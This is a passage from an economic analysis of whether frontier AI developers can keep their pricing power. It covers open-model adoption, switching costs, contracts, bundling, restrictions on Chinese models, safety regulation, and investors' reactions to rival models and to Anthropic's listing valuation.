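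The best evidence on how often customers change developers is from 2025, before the 2026 price war and rise in open-model use. Tully, Das and colleagues (2025), in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for Menlo Ventures. Over the previous year, 66 percent had upgraded to newer models from their existing supplier, 23 percent had not changed models and 11 percent had switched suppliers.

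### Are businesses moving to open models?

Surveys and usage records both show businesses using open-weight models more, but they differ on how fast use is growing. Databricks, whose platform businesses use to manage data and run AI, reported the largest increase (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). Ramp's records show a much smaller one (Fortune, 2026).

| Source | What it measures | Period | Change |
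|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Open models' share of US businesses' tokens | September 2025 to September 2026 | 11% to 19% |
| Menlo Ventures | Open models' share of their spending on models | September 2025 to September 2026 | 6% to 4% |
| Blake | Open models' share of business tokens on Databricks | July to November 2026 | 7.3% to 30.9% |
| Fortune | Share of Ramp's AI-buying customers that pay a platform serving open models | January to July 2026 | 4.5% to 6.1% |

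Open models gained use but lost spending because their average price fell by about two-thirds, to 13 cents per million tokens, against about 70 cents for closed models. Spending records also omit companies that run the models themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models and told congressional investigators they had paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

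The telecoms company AT&T runs about 40 percent of its AI work on open models and aims for 70 percent within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). It processes 45 billion tokens a day. If those percentages refer to tokens, the move would save about $2.8 million a year at Menlo's average prices, which is little for a company of AT&T's size. But AT&T's bill may be much higher than those averages imply if it uses the most expensive closed models.

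The dating app Tinder has a stronger reason to economise because its estimated yearly AI bill rose from $1 million in January 2026 to $10 million in July. Its technology chief thinks current frontier models are good enough for about 90 percent of its tasks, so Tinder would have little reason to pay a premium for that work once open models matched them.

Many other businesses are still deciding whether to adopt open models. In August, PwC's chief AI engineer said clients often asked about them but had not adopted them at scale (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). In November, Capgemini found that 58 percent of 259 executives expected to use open models more.

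### Data, memory and agents

Developers can make a product hard to replace by storing information about the customer. ChatGPT's company knowledge feature, for example, draws on an organisation's own files. Narayanan and Kapur argue that over time customers build up conversation histories, searchable document collections, custom instructions and tests, which they would have to recreate if they switched providers.

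Customers can limit this dependence by keeping the data in their own systems and by not customising a model too heavily. PayPal fine-tuned a model (trained it further on the company's own examples) for a shopping agent, but later decided to fine-tune less because it would have to repeat the work for every new model. Fine-tuning ties a customer to one version of a model, so it is little use to a developer that wants to sell that customer the next version.

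Developers can also supply the toolkits that customers use to build agents, such as OpenAI's Agents SDK. In VentureBeat's August survey, 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Both samples are small, and the figures don't measure whether the companies would stay after a price rise.

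An agent is harder to switch to another model than a chatbot because engineers adapt its prompts, permissions and tools to one model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, thinks the code around the model affects results more than the choice between frontier models. Box now tests different combinations of code and model, which makes either easier to replace. Narayanan and Kapur add that open standards could keep the software that coordinates agents simple and replaceable, in which case customers and the firms that install agents would keep most of the value.

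DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, although it could replace most of the others more easily. But DoorDash pays the model's developer nothing, so the difficulty of switching earns that developer no revenue. A developer can charge for a customer's dependence only if it controls the customer's access to the model.

### Contracts

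OpenAI and Anthropic, like cloud companies, sign some customers to committed-spend contracts. Suppose a customer prepays $1 million and has used $400,000 of it when a rival offers an equally good model for 30 percent less. The rival would charge $420,000 for the remaining $600,000 of work, but the customer can't recover its prepayment, so it has no reason to move until the credit runs out.

These contracts are still too small to protect much of Anthropic's revenue. The $10.8 billion that its customers had committed by June equals less than two months of sales at its third-quarter pace. Forrester advises buyers to resist long contracts and consider using several models. Narayanan and Kapur expect that, before signing, experienced purchasing departments will demand the right to move their data and systems. And a contract only postpones competition, because rivals can bid again when it expires.

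### Bundling

Google and Microsoft can sell AI to businesses more easily because they can add Gemini and Copilot to office software that businesses already buy. A standalone developer has to persuade those businesses to approve a new supplier and a new bill. Wang and colleagues found that 65 percent of large companies preferred an established software supplier's AI product when one was available, because of trust, integration and simpler purchasing.

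Among the largest companies in Morning Consult's survey, 73 percent had approved or were using Copilot, 47 percent Gemini, 44 percent ChatGPT Enterprise and 20 percent Claude. But wide distribution doesn't guarantee revenue. Menlo estimates that Google's share of business API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40 to 55 percent.

Bundling works best where the seller's software already runs the customer's daily work. ServiceNow takes 91 percent of spending on AI applications for IT departments, and Workday 68 percent for human resources, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), which draws on Menlo's report. In coding, newer AI companies take 96 percent of spending. Programmers can easily tell when a bundled tool is worse. When some tried the coding tool Cursor, their satisfaction score for Microsoft's Copilot dropped by 48 points,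 according to an earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey.

Much of the gain from bundling may go to the software company instead of the model developer. A business that buys Copilot is Microsoft's customer, so Microsoft can change Copilot's model without the business having to migrate anything. Google is better placed because it owns both the office software and the model. Forrester thinks Anthropic may use money from its stock-market listing to buy software companies, build Claude into their products and keep other models out.

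### Habit and trust

People get used to a model's style and to the tricks that make it work well. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after many ChatGPT users protested its removal. Buyers often can't judge the quality of writing or advice even after they receive it, so they may rely on the supplier's reputation, as they do with lawyers. Narayanan and Kapur expect this to soften price competition. Employees who stop doing a task themselves may also become dependent on the tool.

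Habit is weaker when software chooses the model. The technology chief of Tetrate, a routing company, says some customers no longer care which model they get. They still start with one team and check that the answers are as good as before, then let the router choose by default.

Banks, hospitals and public bodies also need someone to answer for errors, keep records for auditors and store data in an approved place. Taboga points out that downloaded model weights provide none of this. But an American host can supply some of these assurances for a Chinese model, and Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer businesses contractual protection, so trust gives them more of an advantage over unfamiliar suppliers than over each other.

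### Charging by result

A developer could charge for finished work instead of tokens. The customer-service startup Sierra, for example, has charged for each case its AI agents resolve. Suppose a company spends $10 in staff time on a support request and an AI agent can resolve it with 20 cents of computing. A fee of $2 saves the company $8 and leaves the agent's seller $1.80. If computing costs then halve, the fee doesn't automatically fall the way a price tied to tokens might.

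However, a rival can offer to resolve the same request for $1. Charging by result therefore raises margins only when something else, such as a better agent or high switching costs, keeps customers from leaving. Results are also hard to measure, because a customer can put three problems into one request and a seller can close a request without solving anything. Narayanan and Kapur think developers know too little about their customers' operations to charge this way widely in the short term.

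### Restrictions on Chinese models

Governments may remove some of the alternatives that keep prices down. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they recommend barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendations are not yet law.

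A ban on Chinese models would give closed developers more pricing power over the contractors it covered. Menlo estimates that Chinese models receive 89 percent of US businesses' spending on open models, so these contractors would have few established substitutes. Suppose a contractor can use a Chinese model for 13 cents per million tokens and gets 30 cents more value from a closed one. It will pay up to 43 cents for the closed model. If the best permitted open model is as good as the Chinese one but costs 40 cents, the contractor will pay up to 70 cents for the closed model.

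The effect would spread if contractors dropped Chinese models from all their work to avoid running two systems. It would shrink if officials couldn't enforce the ban. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with each other for the contractors' business.

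The chairs also want the United States to build its own open models. If that effort succeeded, closed developers could have less pricing power than they do today, because businesses could use cheap models without the security worries that now deter some of them.

China may also restrict the supply. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not selling access to them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports.

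American hosts could therefore keep serving the Chinese models they have already downloaded. If China withheld newer versions, those models would slowly fall behind closed ones, and closed developers could charge more as the gap grew. Chinese developers might sell their newest models only through their own APIs. They could then set prices without competition from independent hosts pushing them towards the cost of serving, and customers like Airbnb that insist on American servers would have to use other models. If China readily granted licences for open models, little would change.

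### Safety rules

Dario Amodei has proposed legal duties for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei defends the plan on safety grounds. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

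A rule can make AI safer and still protect established companies. If complying cost $200 million a year, that would be 0.25 percent of Anthropic's revenue at November's pace, but 20 percent of revenue for a newcomer with $1 billion in sales. The newcomer would face a high barrier even without the rule, because a single frontier training run already costs about $1.5 billion by one projection. A year of compliance would add 13 percent to that.

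The waiting period could hurt the leading developer. If rivals erode a lead at a rate of 0.6 a year, as in the earlier example, they would close 9 to 14 percent of the gap during the wait, and perhaps more if they were abroad and didn't have to wait. But if every serious competitor had to wait, developers might spend less on training while charging the same prices, so their profits could rise without any gain in pricing power.

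How regulators treat open-weight models could affect pricing power more than the cost of compliance does. Developers can't recall weights they have published, so a rule requiring them to keep control of a frontier model after release would in effect forbid them to publish its weights. Closed developers would then face less of the low-priced competition that now limits what they can charge.

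## Financial markets: reactions to rival models and the profits that valuations require

Investors lose money if they misjudge a developer's future profits, so they have more at stake than survey respondents. Their reaction to a strong rival model might therefore show whether they expect developers to keep charging well above cost.

### Reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

An event study measures how share prices change in the days around a piece of news, usually after subtracting the change expected from overall market movements. If nothing else important happened in those days, the remaining change is an estimate of how much the news changed investors' expectations of each company's future profits.

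Taboga compared market reactions to two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, but didn't subtract the movement of the wider market. Investors reacted slowly to R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January. Prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after analysts had examined the model and the first adoption figures were out. K3 came out on 16 July, and prices fell almost immediately. The price comparison covers one trading day for R1 and two for K3, excluding weekends.

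| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no figure | −1.8% |
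| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |

The broad indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga thinks investors took R1 as news about the demand for chips. DeepSeek had put the computing cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, whereas the estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was $170 million. If other developers could also train and serve good models that cheaply, analysts' forecasts of chip sales were too high. Nvidia fell nearly twice as far as the chip index. Meta, which buys chips for its own use, rose slightly.

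Moonshot AI made no comparable claim about K3 and charged close to frontier prices for it. On Taboga's reading, investors learned of one more credible supplier, and shares in the companies most like Moonshot fell the most. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived, and MiniMax had the only leading open model that could accept images and video directly. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open models, but their shares barely fell, presumably because most of their profit comes from other businesses. Nvidia fell less than the chip index this time, so there is little sign that K3 hurt it in particular.

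The small falls for OpenAI and Anthropic could mean that investors thought their products and customer relationships would protect them. Taboga leans towards this view but calls the evidence from the large American companies "informative, but not decisive", since stakes in AI developers are only a small part of those companies' businesses. Another explanation is that investors had already priced in tough competition. Share prices respond to surprises, and by July 2026 Chinese companies had been releasing strong open models for a year and a half, so one more might have changed few investors' minds, even if they expected margins to shrink.

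### Other news in the same days

Taboga doesn't claim that either release caused the falls. Both releases came while companies were reporting quarterly results. In July 2026, chip shares were also falling generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga chose the date ranges by following market commentary and accepts that their exact limits are somewhat arbitrary.

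The models may have lowered share prices by more than the observed falls, because other news could have pushed prices up. If K3 alone would have lowered a company's shares by 8 percent, and good quarterly results raised them by 3 percent, the observed fall would be about 5 percent.

Subtracting the market's movement would not solve this problem, because it would remove only news that affects all companies equally, and a general fall in chip shares hits Nvidia much harder than the average company. The contrast between the two episodes rests on only two events, but it is more persuasive than any single figure because Zhipu's 35 percent loss is hard to attribute to a war or to American earnings reports.

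### The profit behind a $2 trillion valuation

Share prices can also be judged by the future profits needed to justify them. In late October, Tully reported that Anthropic was expected to list at a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, and doubted that any reasonable forecast would justify that valuation.

If investors pay 25 times yearly earnings, a developer valued at $2 trillion has to earn $80 billion a year. The revenue it needs depends on its net margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes. It needs $320 billion at a net margin of 25 percent, and $1.6 trillion at the 5 percent that the essay *Up the Stack* assumes for commoditised inference.

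Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had given an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, but the company charged $83. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), and seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

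Published figures for Anthropic's value differ widely because they use different counts of its shares. 第一财经's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) gives a value of $1.57 trillion on 3 December, when the shares were at $119.90, which implies about 13 billion shares. Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives a value of $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies about 18 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but has not yet issued. On that count, the company was worth about $2.17 trillion on 3 December.

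The choice of count also explains most of the disagreement about Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) put it briefly above $2 trillion, while *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) gave a much lower figure.

The table repeats the sum for both counts. It also includes OpenAI, which had reportedly lowered the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

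| Valuation | Yearly profit needed at 25 times earnings | Revenue needed at a 25% net margin | Revenue needed at a 5% net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion, the top of the range before listing | $80 billion | $320 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| Anthropic on 3 December, smaller share count | $63 billion | $251 billion | $1.26 trillion |
| Anthropic on 3 December, larger share count | $87 billion | $347 billion | $1.74 trillion |
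| OpenAI's reported target | $50 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |

Anthropic's revenue run rate in late November was $81 billion. On the smaller share count, earning the profit its valuation requires would take about three times that revenue at a 25 percent margin and more than fifteen times at 5 percent. At its recent pace of growth, Anthropic could plausibly triple its sales. At fifteen times its current sales, Anthropic, one of several frontier developers, would have revenue equal to about 1 percent of the world's economic output.

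Anthropic's recent results are far below a 25 percent net margin and include an operating loss in the third quarter. To reach that margin with corporate tax at 21 percent, the company would have to keep about 32 percent of its revenue before tax. Excluding the one-off charge for donations, computing took 58 percent of revenue that quarter and other costs took about a third. Anthropic would have to reduce other costs to about a tenth of revenue if computing stayed at 58 percent, or reduce computing to about 35 percent if other costs stayed at a third. Growth can lower either share, but only if price cuts don't offset the savings.

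Investors can wait for these profits, though waiting raises the amount they need. Someone who wants 10 percent a year and receives no dividends needs a $1.57 trillion company to be worth $2.53 trillion after five years. At 25 times earnings, that value requires a yearly profit of $101 billion. With a 25 percent margin, Anthropic's revenue would have to reach about $405 billion, growing 38 percent a year from November's run rate. With a 5 percent margin, revenue would have to reach $2 trillion, growing 90 percent a year. If Anthropic issued new shares during those five years, the revenue required would be higher in both cases.

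The multiple of 25 is an assumption too. At 40 times earnings, Anthropic's value on 3 December required a yearly profit of $39 billion, and at 15 times it required $105 billion. Some valuations depend even more on profits in the distant future. After K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly planning a Hong Kong listing at about $30 billion. At 25 times earnings, it would need a yearly profit of $1.2 billion, four times its annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June.

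### Why these prices are weak evidence

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures in Taboga's comparison come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where people could bet on a company's value before its shares were listed. Taboga warns that few people traded these futures and that their returns are not directly comparable with those on ordinary shares. The gap between OpenAI's 5.0 percent fall and Anthropic's 1.8 percent may therefore have had more to do with who happened to be trading than with how exposed each company was to K3.

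Anthropic's listing has replaced those futures with real shares, but only a small part of the company trades freely. The public offering covered 1.127 billion shares, less than 9 percent of even the smaller count of total shares. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17 (Condon and Ortutay, *Anthropic IPO breaks record as shares surge 17%*, 2026). The price fell to $73.85 on 25 November, then reached a record close of $121.04 on 3 December (快科技, *Anthropic上演大反转*, 2026). The next morning it touched $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within minutes of the market opening (每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

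The shares gained 64 percent in the eight days from the low to the record close. On the smaller count, the revenue Anthropic needed to justify its valuation at a 25 percent margin rose from about $155 billion to $254 billion. Its long-run prospects probably did not change that much in so short a time.

Some investors also buy Anthropic shares for reasons unrelated to its margins. The company joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and funds that track the index may buy about $6 billion of its shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). These funds have to buy whatever the price. Several of the seven companies that bought shares privately supply Anthropic with chips or computing, so they may gain from its spending even if their Anthropic shares do badly.

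Investors badly misjudged the railway and telecoms booms, and the studies of asset growth suggest that such errors are common. Investors can also be too pessimistic. If they sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected chip sales to suffer, they were wrong about the following year, when its quarterly revenue almost doubled.

Even a perfectly rational share price would not reveal expected margins, because it combines them with expected growth. Imagine a company that pays all its profit to shareholders and whose profit grows at a steady rate forever. Its value is

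value = next year's profit / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the growth rate. With r at 10 percent and g at 6 percent, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit. If it has revenue of $251 billion and a net margin of 25 percent, that comes to $1.57 trillion.

The company's value falls by a third, to about $1.05 trillion, if investors lower their growth forecast from 6 to 4 percent. It falls by the same amount if they keep the growth forecast but expect competition to cut the margin from 25 to 16.7 percent. A fall in the share price alone therefore doesn't show whether investors expect slower growth or weaker pricing power.

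Anthropic's own valuation is ambiguous in the same way. Private investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and the offer price in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion on the larger share count. Between those dates, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly cut their prices. Investors may have concluded that the price war would do little harm to margins, or expected thinner margins on far more sales. Tully notes that the number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year had risen from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 by the time it filed its prospectus. That growth would support a higher valuation in either case.

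Now that Anthropic's shares trade, the next strong and cheap open model will allow a better comparison of how developers' and chip makers' shares react than R1 or K3 did. If Anthropic's shares fell while chip makers' rose, that would fit with investors believing that customers will use more AI and developers will earn less on it. If both fell, investors might instead be worried about demand or funding for new data centres.
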